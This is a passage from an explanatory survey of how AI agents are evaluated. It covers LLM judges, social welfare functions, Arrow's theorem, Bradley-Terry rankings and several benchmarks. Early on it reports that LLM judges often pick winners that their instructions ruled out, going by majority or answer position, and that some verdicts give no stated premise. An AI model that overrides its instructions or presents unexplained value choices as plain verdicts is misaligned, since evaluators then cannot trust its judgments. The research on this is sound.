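*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model judges decline to pick a winner when a checklist doesn't determine one. The paper calls it *silent value completion* when a judge picks one anyway without stating the trade-off behind the choice. Its benchmark, *TradeoffBench*, contains pairs of answers to simple questions, such as which of two numbers is larger. Each answer passes or fails each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. A program checks the marks,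 so the researchers know which answer is better on each criterion.

In the main test, the judges saw only a list of whether each criterion favoured answer A, answer B or neither, without the answers themselves. They were told to choose an answer only if it dominated the other, and to declare the comparison undetermined if each answer was better on at least one criterion. The instructions explicitly ruled out weights, priorities and majority votes.

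Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, got all 2,566 cases of dominance and all 289 ties right. On the 1,345 conflicts, they often chose a winner when they should have withheld a verdict, at rates from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

To find out what drove these choices, Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers and asked again. The six models picked the same answer both times for only 577 of their 2,233 original choices, about a quarter. In all 577, they picked the answer that was better on more criteria, even though the instructions had forbidden majority rule. Many of the other choices depended on position. For instance, GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer was labelled A in both orders on 766 pairs.

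A majority vote gives every criterion equal weight. In the hotel example, B is better than A on two wishes but noisier, so a judge that uses a majority vote would choose B for a user who cares most about quiet.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the judges had exact marks. Pan and colleagues ran three models on all 243 possible combinations of five marks, in both orders and three formats, with three repetitions. Without reasoning, the models chose a winner in 21% of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. With reasoning, they did so twice. In one case, the model identified a four-to-one conflict but still chose the majority's side.

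The format of the marks also mattered. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 79% of conflicts when the marks were a list of words but in only 8% when they were in a table. An evaluator who already has the marks can avoid both problems by applying the rule with a few lines of code.

Judges usually have to both read and mark the answers. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, with reasoning, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for a total of 400 presentations. When the instructions included the rule, the model never chose a winner. When they left the trade-off open and allowed it to call a comparison undetermined, it chose a winner in 176 presentations (44%). In 119 of those (29.8% of all presentations), it gave no premise for its choice, such as that correctness matters more than brevity.

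GPT-6.1-sol usually chose a winner when more criteria favoured one answer than the other. It chose a winner in 5% of presentations where one criterion favoured each answer, 66% where the split was two to one and 96% where it was four to one. When it chose a winner in an uneven split, it always chose the answer favoured by more criteria.

Someone who reads only one of these verdicts can't tell whether it follows from the checklist or from the judge's own view of what matters. The judge broke no rule, since the instructions didn't forbid weighing the criteria or require an explanation, and many users would be happy with a verdict based on a four-to-one split. The test covered only one leading model, on artificial questions, so the 29.8% doesn't show how common such verdicts are in practice.

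A judge given an explicit rule can still miss the conflict. Pan and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1-sol on 23 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers for which four people agreed that each answer was better on something. Even with the rule, the model chose a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. Each time, it had marked the winner as better on something and worse on nothing, so its choice followed from its marks. Using a program to apply the rule to the marks wouldn't change these results, because the model and the people disagree about the marks themselves. People's marks differ too, so a verdict that follows from one person's marks may not suit another.

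### The price of deciding more cases

An evaluator who needs more verdicts can narrow the range of weights and disclose having done so. Pan and colleagues measured how often one chatbot dominates another in HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare two chatbots on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flows, and trust and safety, then pick an overall winner. One chatbot dominated in 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. In those cases, excluding the ones people called a tie overall, people picked the other chatbot only 0.9% of the time.

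The researchers then declared that each of the four weights must lie between 0.20 and 0.40. This settles every comparison where three criteria favour one chatbot and one favours the other, because the three have a combined weight of at least 0.60. It doesn't settle a two-to-one split with one criterion tied, because the lone criterion could have a weight of 0.40 and the other two 0.20 each, and the chatbots would tie. Equal weights would settle those splits too.

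| How the four criteria split | Share of comparisons | What the evaluator has to assume | Disagreement with the person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.0% | Every weight is positive | 0.9% |
| Three to one | 2.5% | Each weight is between 0.20 and 0.40 | 3.9% |
| Two to one, one tied | 7.3% | The weights are equal | 13.1% |

The declared range decided 2.5 percentage points more comparisons, but the disagreement rate on the added comparisons was about four times as high as on the others. Because so few were added, the rate across all decided comparisons rose only from 0.87% to 0.97%. An evaluator who reports only the overall rate would hide how much less reliable the added verdicts are.

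A different range of weights can reflect a different view of what matters. Pan and colleagues also tried a range that gave trust and safety a weight of up to 0.55. A chatbot that was worse only on trust and safety could then lose despite being better on the other three criteria, so the rule left those comparisons undecided. This precaution seems sensible, because the verdicts it withheld had disagreed with people 6.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the other three-to-one splits. However, each figure rests on only 14 disagreements.

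HUMAINE probably understates how much people give up when they choose between options. The same person rated the criteria and chose the winner, and someone who likes a chatbot overall may rate it higher on every criterion. By contrast, someone who wants a hotel that is both quiet and central often has to give up some of one to get the other.

If users can't put bounds on their weights, an evaluator can ask them to choose between a few reference options. Suppose the user prefers hotel A to hotel B. Quiet must then outweigh the station and the gym together, so the evaluator can infer that A also beats C, but not how B compares with C. Greco and colleagues point out that, in theory, each new choice that dominance doesn't already explain settles more comparisons.

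Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 people from MultiPref, a dataset of judgments on the helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness of chatbot answers. For each person, they took up to four early comparisons in which each answer was better on at least one of these qualities, and used the person's overall choices to narrow the set of possible weights. They then applied the remaining weights to that person's later comparisons.

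The method settled 110 more of the 4,847 later comparisons than dominance alone, a gain of 2.3 percentage points. The person had an overall favourite in 106 of those added comparisons, and 16 of the 106 results were wrong. That is an error rate of 15.1%, compared with 0.7% for dominance. For two of the 80 people, no set of weights could reproduce the early choices, so the researchers used dominance alone for them.

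Using up to eight choices instead of four didn't help. The method then added only 98 verdicts, with 16 errors among 95, partly because no set of weights now fit the choices of four people. People may choose inconsistently, or they may have preferences that no weighted sum can represent. The test also used whatever comparisons came first, and for fourteen people these provided no information about the weights. Carefully chosen questions might do better, but an evaluator would still need to check the verdicts against further choices by the same people.

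### Withholding a verdict when someone has to choose

Pan and colleagues argue that an evaluator with no further information about trade-offs should leave a conflict undecided. Any other verdict adds a preference the user never expressed. If the evaluator reports such a verdict as a plain win, readers will think the user's preferences implied it.

But a traveller still needs a hotel, and a company still has to pick an agent. Refusing to decide becomes impractical as checklists grow. If two outcomes differ on ten preferences, and each difference is equally likely to favour either, the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. The few comparisons where one does dominate would show little about how well agents make compromises. A verdict based on equal weights can also be useful. Even on the two-to-one splits in HUMAINE, that verdict matched the person's choice about 87%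 of the time when the person had one.

A comparison between agents may also be easier to settle than a comparison between single bookings. Suppose agent X books a quiet hotel far from the station, and agent Y books a noisy one next to it. This trip alone doesn't settle which agent did better. On a second trip, both book noisy hotels, but only X's is near the station. Over both trips, X has provided quiet once and a convenient location once, while Y has provided only a convenient location once. X therefore scores higher under any positive weights that stay the same for both trips. An evaluator choosing an agent should add up the differences on each preference across tasks before testing whether the sign of *D* can change.

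When reviewers are available, the evaluator can send them the undecided cases. In HUMAINE, the two-to-one splits made up 8.3% of the verdicts that equal weights produced but 54% of the wrong ones, so checking them first would be a good use of reviewers' time. When no reviewers are available, the evaluator can report the condition on which the result depends, such as "Hotel A is better if quiet matters more to you than the station and the gym together." Most travellers can decide for themselves whether that condition is true for them.

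## How should the preferences of several people be combined?

One booking often has to serve several people. If friends travel together, an evaluator can work out the trip's utility for each of them, but still needs one score for the trip. A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into a single score.

Even a benchmark with one user per task combines several people's preferences when the evaluator averages scores over tasks from different users. An agent can then make up for failing one user by pleasing another.

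### Sum, minimum and product

Suppose Ana and Ben are travelling together. Plan X gives Ana a utility of 0.9 and Ben 0.3. Plan Y gives Ana 0.6 and Ben 0.55. Ranking the plans by the sum of utilities puts X first, because Ana would lose 0.30 by switching to Y and Ben would gain only 0.25. Ranking by the minimum, which is the worst-off person's utility, puts Y first. Ranking by the product also puts Y first, because the product depends on proportional changes, and switching to Y lowers Ana's utility by a third but raises Ben's by 83%.

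Now suppose Ben had reported his utilities on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. His tastes are the same, but all his numbers double.

| Rule | X (0.9, 0.3) | Y (0.6, 0.55) | X, Ben doubled (0.9, 0.6) | Y, Ben doubled (0.6, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | **1.20** | 1.15 | 1.50 | **1.70** |
| Minimum | 0.30 | **0.55** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.27 | **0.33** | 0.54 | **0.66** |

The sum now favours Y, because Ben's gain counts twice as much. The minimum produces a tie. The product still favours Y, because doubling Ben's numbers doubles both products.

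But the product depends on where each scale starts. If Ben's scale ran from 1 to 2, the products would be 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 for X and 0.6 × 1.55 = 0.93 for Y, so X would win. An evaluator who uses the product therefore has to decide which outcome counts as zero for each person, such as staying at home.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of someone who can't use a concert ticket and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. That person has to compare how much each friend would gain. Adding up people's scores requires the same kind of comparison, such as whether Ana's loss is larger than Ben's gain. If the combined score is instead the minimum, we have to compare levels, such as whether Ben is worse off under X than Ana is under Y.

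Many economists and philosophers, most influentially Lionel Robbins in 1932, have denied that comparing different people's utilities is meaningful, because nobody can observe another person's mind. Harsanyi replied that people's utilities differ because of factors such as genes, education and experience, so psychological laws could in principle predict how much a person with given characteristics would enjoy a given situation. People's estimates will often be wrong, especially across cultures, but they are still meaningful. Harsanyi accepted that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much others enjoy an obscure form of abstract art.

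A common way around the problem is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst available plan gets 0 and their best gets 1. If X and Y are the only plans, Ana's utilities for them become 1 and 0 and Ben's become 0 and 1, so the plans tie. They would tie even if Ana cared a great deal about the choice and Ben hardly cared at all. Giving everyone the same range is itself an assumption about how their utilities compare.

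### What Harsanyi proved about sums

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from three assumptions about choice under uncertainty. Each person judges gambles by expected utility, anyone judging for the group does the same, and the group is indifferent between two gambles if everyone in it is. The third assumption is a version of the *Pareto principle*.

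*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with an example of dividing fruit between two people. The same steps work for Ana and Ben if each gets their own hotel room. Each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst room to 1 for their best. The group's utility, *U*, is 0 when both get their worst room and 1 when both get their best. The aim is to find *U*(*a*, *b*), the group's utility when Ana's room is worth *a* to her and Ben's is worth *b* to him.

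Consider two coin tosses. In one, heads gives them (*a*, *b*) and tails gives them (0, 0). In the other, heads gives them (*a*, 0) and tails gives them (0, *b*). Ana has an even chance of *a* or 0 in both, and Ben has an even chance of *b* or 0, so neither cares which toss they get. By the Pareto principle, the group doesn't either, and its two expected utilities must be equal:

½*U*(*a*, *b*) + ½ × 0 = ½*U*(*a*, 0) + ½*U*(0, *b*)

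Hence *U*(*a*, *b*) = *U*(*a*, 0) + *U*(0, *b*). Ana is also indifferent between a room worth *a* and a gamble that gives her the best room with probability *a* and the worst one otherwise. If Ben gets his worst room either way, the group must be indifferent too, so *U*(*a*, 0) = *a* × *U*(1, 0). The same argument applies to Ben. Writing *w*₁ for *U*(1, 0) and *w*₂ for *U*(0, 1) gives

*U*(*a*, *b*) = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*.

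The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Ana's and Ben's weights add up to 1, X beats Y whenever Ana's weight is above about 0.45. Doubling Ben's scale has the same effect as doubling his weight, so the evaluator still has to compare the two people. Under a stronger Pareto principle, a plan is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This principle at least ensures that every weight is positive.

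As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount, the economist Amartya Sen thought the theorem had little relevance to social ethics. The standard objection is that utilities derived from a person's choices among gambles may not measure how well off the person is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also discuss objections to the premises, including Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to the assumption that the group follows expected utility. Suppose Ana and Ben want the only quiet room equally badly. With equal weights, giving it to Ana is as good as tossing a coin for it, but many people would find the coin toss fairer.

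Scoring each outcome by the minimum or the product can also favor an agent that leaves everyone worse off over time. Suppose one agent plans many trips for Ana and Ben and gives each of them a utility of 0.4 every time. Another gives one of them 1 and the other 0, alternating who gets the 1. Both people average 0.5 with the second agent, so both are better off with it over time. But its minimum and product are zero on every trip, so averaging either score across trips would rank it below the first. The evaluator can avoid this by averaging each person's utility over all the trips before taking the minimum or the product.

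### When people give only rankings

An evaluator who doesn't trust utilities can ask people to rank the plans instead. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rank three holidays.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Beach | City | Hiking |
| Ben | City | Hiking | Beach |
| Chloe | Hiking | Beach | City |

Ana and Chloe prefer the beach to the city, Ana and Ben prefer the city to hiking, and Ben and Chloe prefer hiking to the beach. This is a *majority cycle*. Whichever holiday the agent books, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. Voting in rounds produces a winner, but the winner depends on the order of the rounds. Hiking wins if they first vote between the beach and the city, but the beach wins if they first vote between the city and hiking.

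Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) showed that the problem extends beyond majority voting. The now standard form of his theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. It places two conditions on these rules. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's order of two options must also depend only on how each person orders those two, a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the strict preferences of one particular person.

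The independence condition is the most disputed. It excludes methods such as the *Borda count*, which, with three options, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose three of five friends share Ana's ranking and two share Ben's. The city gets 7 points, the beach 6 and hiking 2, so the city wins. If hiking becomes unavailable and the friends vote again, the beach beats the city by three votes to two, even though nobody has changed how they rank the two.

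This may not be a flaw, because where people rank hiking gives a hint about how strongly they feel. Two of the friends would rather hike than go to the beach, while all five like the city at least second best. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021), like many other critics, calls Arrow's condition "an unfortunate idea" and argues that economists were wrong to treat the theorem as a disturbing paradox. Still, the hint can mislead, because the two friends might dislike the beach only slightly and hiking only a little less.

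Utilities provide the missing information about how strong each preference is, but only if the evaluator can compare them between people. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out using the sum or the minimum of people's utilities, because both rely on comparisons between people that rankings don't contain.

### How benchmarks score a group

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 650 simulated group chats about trips in China. Each group has two to six members, and each simulated user has a hidden list of preferences, about 23 on average, that the agent has to find out by asking. The agent earns 2 points for meeting a strong wish ("must") and 1 for meeting a weak one ("prefer"). It loses 2 points for violating a strong dislike ("reject") and 1 for violating a weak one ("avoid"). Unmet wishes and respected dislikes score 0.

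If *uᵢ* is user *i*'s total and *N* is the size of the group, the score is

group utility = (1/*N*)(Σᵢ *uᵢ* − Σₑ(*Kₑ* − 1)).

The second sum penalizes splitting the group. *Kₑ* is the number of subgroups at split *e*, so dividing the group in two for an afternoon adds a penalty of one point before the division by *N*.

Suppose three of four friends mildly prefer hotpot for dinner and the fourth refuses to eat it. Hotpot earns 3 points and loses 2, so it beats a restaurant that nobody has an opinion about. Splitting up scores highest, earning 3 points and losing 1. But if the agent keeps the group together, three mild preferences outweigh one firm refusal. An evaluator who thinks a refusal should be final has to treat it as a hard constraint.

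Adding up everyone's scores can also lead an agent to neglect people who have few wishes. Someone with ten strong wishes can add 20 points to the total, while someone with two weak ones can add only 2, so an agent that has to choose between them gains more by pursuing the longer list. A user with only dislikes can never score above zero.

Users who readily compromise may also lose out. Cheng and colleagues let an agent ask users to compromise, then score the trip against the changed preferences, so a user who gives up a strong wish may look fully satisfied. The benchmark limits each user to two compromises so that the agent can't keep asking the same person to give way. It also stores the original preferences, so an evaluator could score the trip against both sets to see who gave up what.

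A separate fairness score is the lowest user's total divided by the highest user's, multiplied by 100. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest on both group utility (10.47) and fairness (54.2), and the other eight models scored between 41.7 and 52.1 on fairness. Qwen3.5-Plus came third on group utility but seventh on fairness. Across the nine models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is ρ = 0.67.

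A low fairness score doesn't always mean that the agent favoured someone, because the benchmark doesn't rescale each person's points. If one user has ten strong wishes, another has five weak ones, and the agent satisfies them all, the totals are 20 and 5 and the fairness score is 25. Dividing each total by the most that person could earn would give 100, but a weak wish from someone with few wishes would then count for more than a strong wish from someone with many.

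Differences in group utility may also reflect how many preferences the agents identified more than how they balanced people's interests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified 64% of the users' preferences, and no other model identified more than 31%. The formula for group utility doesn't require a trip plan to pass the nine feasibility checks, such as one for opening hours, and no model produced a plan that passed all nine more than 12% of the time.

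*S3IT* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead scores a group's preferences by category. Agents assign seats to simulated guests who may want to watch television, sit with classmates or avoid a relative. Each preference has one of three strengths, which serves as its weight. The benchmark pools all the guests' preferences within a category and calculates the weighted share that the seating plan meets. It then lowers partial scores along a curve, so meeting half of a category's total weight earns only about 7% of the credit.

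The curve penalises plans that leave many preferences unmet, but it doesn't protect individuals from being neglected. Suppose five guests have equally weighted preferences in one category. A plan that meets 80% of them earns about 58% of the credit, whether it leaves a fifth of each guest's preferences unmet or all of one guest's.

*S3IT* also measures whether agents prioritize strong preferences. Its *prioritization gap* is the percentage of strong preferences met minus the percentage of weak ones met. On ten questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a gap of 14.2 and an overall score of 41.4, while three human participants had a gap of 1.7 and a score of 84.7. Sun and colleagues explain that the people tried to accommodate everyone. This was often possible because the researchers had built each puzzle from a seating plan that met every preference.

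A small gap can also mean that an agent ignores how strongly people feel. On the full set of 70 questions, GPT-4o-mini had a gap of 1.6 but scored only 19.3. The gap is most informative when the preferences can't all be met, but these puzzles exclude that case.

### What pooled votes recover

Evaluators often have only a large collection of votes from many people on pairs of options, without utilities or complete rankings. They usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single score and predicts the votes from the differences between scores. These scores can be mistaken for average utilities.

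Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the scores rank the options by Borda count, which here means the average share of votes an option wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited votes, with every pair equally likely to come up. Among the five friends, the city wins 40% of votes against the beach and 100% against hiking, for an average of 70%. The beach wins 60% against each of the others, so the model ranks the city first, even though most of the friends prefer the beach.

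Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects the votes but is missing from the data *hidden context*. In their example, a company asks students whether its college-admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 0.1 in utility from reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain 0.9. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.10 but loses the vote by 80% to 20%, because the votes don't record how much each student cares.

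The model's order matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, under a mild further condition. Roughly, this means no option can be more divisive than the others, but the Pell Grant clearly is. If each person always votes for the option they prefer, no method can recover the order of average utilities in every case, even from unlimited votes. Giving extreme preferences less influence isn't always bad, because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

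The Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If the three friends who prefer the beach pretend to like the city least, the beach gets 6 points, hiking 5 and the city 4, so they get their first choice.

Random inconsistency in people's votes can help, because someone who is nearly indifferent will choose almost at random, while someone who cares a lot will rarely pick the worse option. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how much an evaluator can learn from this. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person chooses *x* over *y* with probability

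1/(1 + e^(−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))).

A larger β means that people choose the better option more reliably. A method's *distortion* is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited votes. If each person votes once and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*D* = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

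With β = 5, *D* is about 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only 40% of the possible average utility. For example, suppose 32% of travellers need a step-free hotel, and the town has only one. They get a utility of 1 from that hotel and 0 from any other. The remaining 68% get 0 from the step-free hotel and 0.2 from each of the others. When the step-free hotel is compared with another, the first group votes for it 99% of the time and the second group votes against it 73% of the time. The vote between any two hotels is therefore about even, although the step-free hotel has an average utility of 0.32 and each of the others only 0.14. The votes don't reflect this difference because the first group cares five times as much but can't be five times as likely to vote for what it wants.

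The Borda count, and therefore a Bradley–Terry ranking, does worse than the best possible method. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at most *D*², or about 6.4 when β = 5. They also show that for large β its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum. A rule called *maximal lotteries* achieves the minimum distortion. It picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other option would beat the pick more often than it would lose to it. In the cycle between Ana, Ben and Chloe, it gives each holiday a one-in-three chance.

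A rule with a better worst-case guarantee can still do worse for some groups. For the five friends, maximal lotteries always picks the beach, because the beach beats each of the other holidays by three votes to two. If the three beach lovers like the city almost as much and the other two hate the beach, the Borda winner gives higher average utility.

These results also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from two anonymous models and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top model could give users much less utility on average than a lower-ranked one. For some ways of choosing which models to pair, they found no limit on how much less, even for a fixed β. This is a concern because Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. But the bounds describe worst cases and don't show how wrong the actual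 leaderboard is.

The analysis also compares how strongly different people care, because it assigns everyone the same β. If Ana is decisive and Ben often hesitates, the model will estimate stronger preferences for Ana, even if they care equally. Evaluators can learn more by recording who cast each vote and asking each person about several pairs. With enough repeated votes from one person, they could estimate that person's utilities separately, up to a constant, but they would still need a way to put different people on the same scale.

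A method that does well for the whole population can still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) address this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* by letting the choice depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated vote per person to learn the policy. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method based on maximal lotteries that treated everyone alike. Their method works only if different people can have different outcomes, as when a café serves several coffees, so it would not help friends choose a hotel to share.

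## What do pairwise human judgments capture that checklists miss?

A checklist covers only what its author thought to write down. Someone comparing two finished bookings can also take into account things nobody listed, such as a steep hill between the hotel and the station. They can notice differences of degree too, as when two hotels both pass as quiet but one is much quieter. But each comparison shows only which outcome the person preferred, so scoring an agent takes many comparisons.

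### From verdicts to scores

The usual tool is again the Bradley–Terry model. If agents *i* and *j* have scores θᵢ and θⱼ, the model assumes that a judge prefers *i*'s outcome to *j*'s with probability

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

A program then finds the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. Leaderboards often convert these scores to the *Elo* scale, which comes from chess. On that scale, an agent that wins a share *p* of its comparisons with another is ahead by

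400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points.

A 67% win rate means odds of 0.67/0.33, or about 2.03. The base-10 logarithm of those odds is about 0.308, and multiplying it by 400 gives an Elo lead of about 123 points.

The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If agent X beats Y 67% of the time and Y beats Z 67% of the time, X is 246 points ahead of Z and should beat it about 80% of the time. This prediction can be badly wrong if preferences are circular, as they were for Ana, Ben and Chloe's holidays.

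The evaluator also must decide how to treat ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties on Chatbot Arena were most common between closely matched models, with a median rate of 21.1%. Dropping the ties makes such models look further apart than they are. Ties also depend on the task. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), draws were over a third more likely on the easiest questions and on the most objective ones, probably because most models answer these equally well. Two agents could tie on a hundred simple bookings and still differ a lot on hard ones.

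An evaluator needs many verdicts to compare two closely matched agents. Distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from 50% with the usual 95% confidence takes about 2,400 independent verdicts.

### What the scores leave out

Elo predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every agent's score wouldn't change them. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had professional designers compare app screens that eleven AI agents had made in the design program Figma. The agents' Elo scores average about 1,000, which isn't a pass mark. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,220 and GPT-6 Astra 1,138, which predicts that designers would choose Opus's work about 62% of the time. The scores could be the same whether every design was excellent or every design was unusable.

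The scores also don't explain why designers preferred one design to another. Language models marked the same designs on a checklist of 22 criteria. Astra was slightly ahead of Opus on layout and user experience but far behind, at 69.9% to 86.4%, on how well it had named and organised the file's layers, which matters to a team that has to edit the file later. The designers' votes can't show whether Astra lost comparisons because of messy files or for some other reason. The checklist and the designers favoured the same design in 76.58% of individual comparisons, so in nearly a quarter of cases the checklist's reasons support a choice the designer didn't make.

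A preference between two outcomes also doesn't show whether both fail the user. Chatbot Arena therefore has a "both are bad" button. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For fourteen pairs that people compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose for every pair. Yet in 2024, the share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model of a pair showed no trend. A leaderboard that counted "both are bad" votes as ordinary ties would not have shown this growing dissatisfaction.

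The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote, so the researchers attribute the change to rising standards. An absolute verdict from 2023 therefore isn't directly comparable to one from 2024. An evaluator can correct for this by having people judge some of the same pairs in every period. When the researchers used other models' pairs for this correction, the average rise fell from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19.

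Comparisons and ratings can also work together. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three genres. Each expert compared the paintings in pairs and also rated them from 1 to 5. The experts agreed more when comparing, with a Kendall's *W* (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings) of 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. They made 612 comparisons for every 50 ratings, but the gap remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

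The researchers then used the comparisons to order the paintings and set the scale using the ratings that experts agreed on. An evaluator of booking agents could do the same. If a user marks a few hotels as "fine" or "unacceptable", comparisons with those hotels show roughly where the others fall.

### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty tasks

It's hard to test whether comparisons or checklists rank work better, because there is rarely an independent ranking to check them against. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) constructed one. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses at three levels of quality to 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as answering the arguments in an opponent's brief. They prompted the model to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position,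 and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level.

The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one response from each level and either scored all three on a checklist or compared them in pairs. Legal experts wrote the checklists, which had 2 to 26 criteria and deducted points for faults such as invented facts. The lawyers gave 1,539 checklist scores and 1,530 pairwise verdicts.

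| | Checklists | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation (ρ) with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Win rate of the higher-level response | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which the higher-level response won, with equal checklist scores counting as half a win. The comparisons did better than the checklists on both measures and took less than half the time.

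The difference in ρ looks much larger than the difference in win rate because ρ uses pooled judgments. For each task, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts and averaged the checklist scores, then compared the resulting orders with the intended one. Each pair of levels had about 17 verdicts per task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time and they err independently, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time, so pooling mediocre individual judgments gives a nearly perfect order. Pooling can't do this for a checklist if its average scores don't follow the intended order. The win rate is more relevant to an evaluator who has one judge compare two outcomes once.

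The checklists did badly partly because they rarely separated the responses. About three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties. Even between "excellent" and "intermediate" responses, the better one got more points 14.1% of the time and fewer points 10.5% of the time. In a sample of five checklists, most criteria matched one of the six qualities, but mainly completeness. A response can earn a mark for mentioning the right point even if its analysis is shallow. The result is therefore evidence against these particular checklists, and a set with more criteria about depth and judgment might have done better.

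Deductions made little difference to the lawyers' checklist rankings, but they mattered when GPT-5.4 marked the responses. It gave "excellent" responses 10.3 points for their merits and "intermediate" ones 9.4, then deducted 3.0 and 1.9 points for faults, so the "excellent" responses scored slightly lower overall (7.3 against 7.5). GPT-5.4 may have penalised harmless extra material. But the longer responses may also have contained more mistakes, in which case marking with the checklist caught faults that a two-minute comparison could easily miss.

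### How much of the advantage was length?

The "excellent" responses were typically about twice as long as the "intermediate" ones. Always picking the longer response would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers' choices did.

To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues kept the "excellent" responses and had the model rewrite the lower-level ones to be longer than them by about as much as they had been shorter. When 12 of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons, the win rate of the "excellent" responses fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

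Suppose being longer adds *L* percentage points to the win rate of the "excellent" response, being shorter subtracts *L*, and all other differences add *Q*. Then

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3 and 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7,

which gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0. About 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance therefore went with length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval for the remaining share of 6% to 57%.

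This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal analysis may cover exceptions that a client needs to know about. Asking for a longer text may also have changed the lower-level responses in other ways. But the estimated win rate without any advantage from length is 57%, close to the checklists' 54%. The figures come from different samples, and the checklist figure isn't corrected for length, so it is unclear how much better the comparisons would be if every response were equally long.

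The test also provides little evidence about conflicting preferences. The prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together, so an "excellent" response was supposed to be at least as good as the others in every way. The lawyers mostly had to spot which response was better all round, whereas someone choosing between hotels A and B has to decide what to give up. Real legal work is more mixed, since a memo can be thorough but muddled. A follow-up with mixed levels found a similar advantage for comparisons, but only with language models as judges.

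More experienced lawyers' verdicts weren't closer to the intended order. In pairwise comparisons, lawyers with four to seven years of practice chose the higher-level response 74.3% of the time, while those with at least twenty years chose it 55.7% of the time. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. Those lawyers may also have been less impressed by length, or had a different idea of good work.

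How much time pairwise comparison saves depends on the number of outcomes. Three responses make three pairs, so the lawyers made as many comparisons as checklist assessments. With ten agents there are 45 pairs, and at the median times one judge would need about 86 minutes to compare every pair on one task, but only 47 minutes to score all ten on a checklist. Judges can skip many pairs if the Bradley–Terry model is used, though each skipped pair makes the ranking rely more on indirect evidence.

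### When a language model makes the comparison

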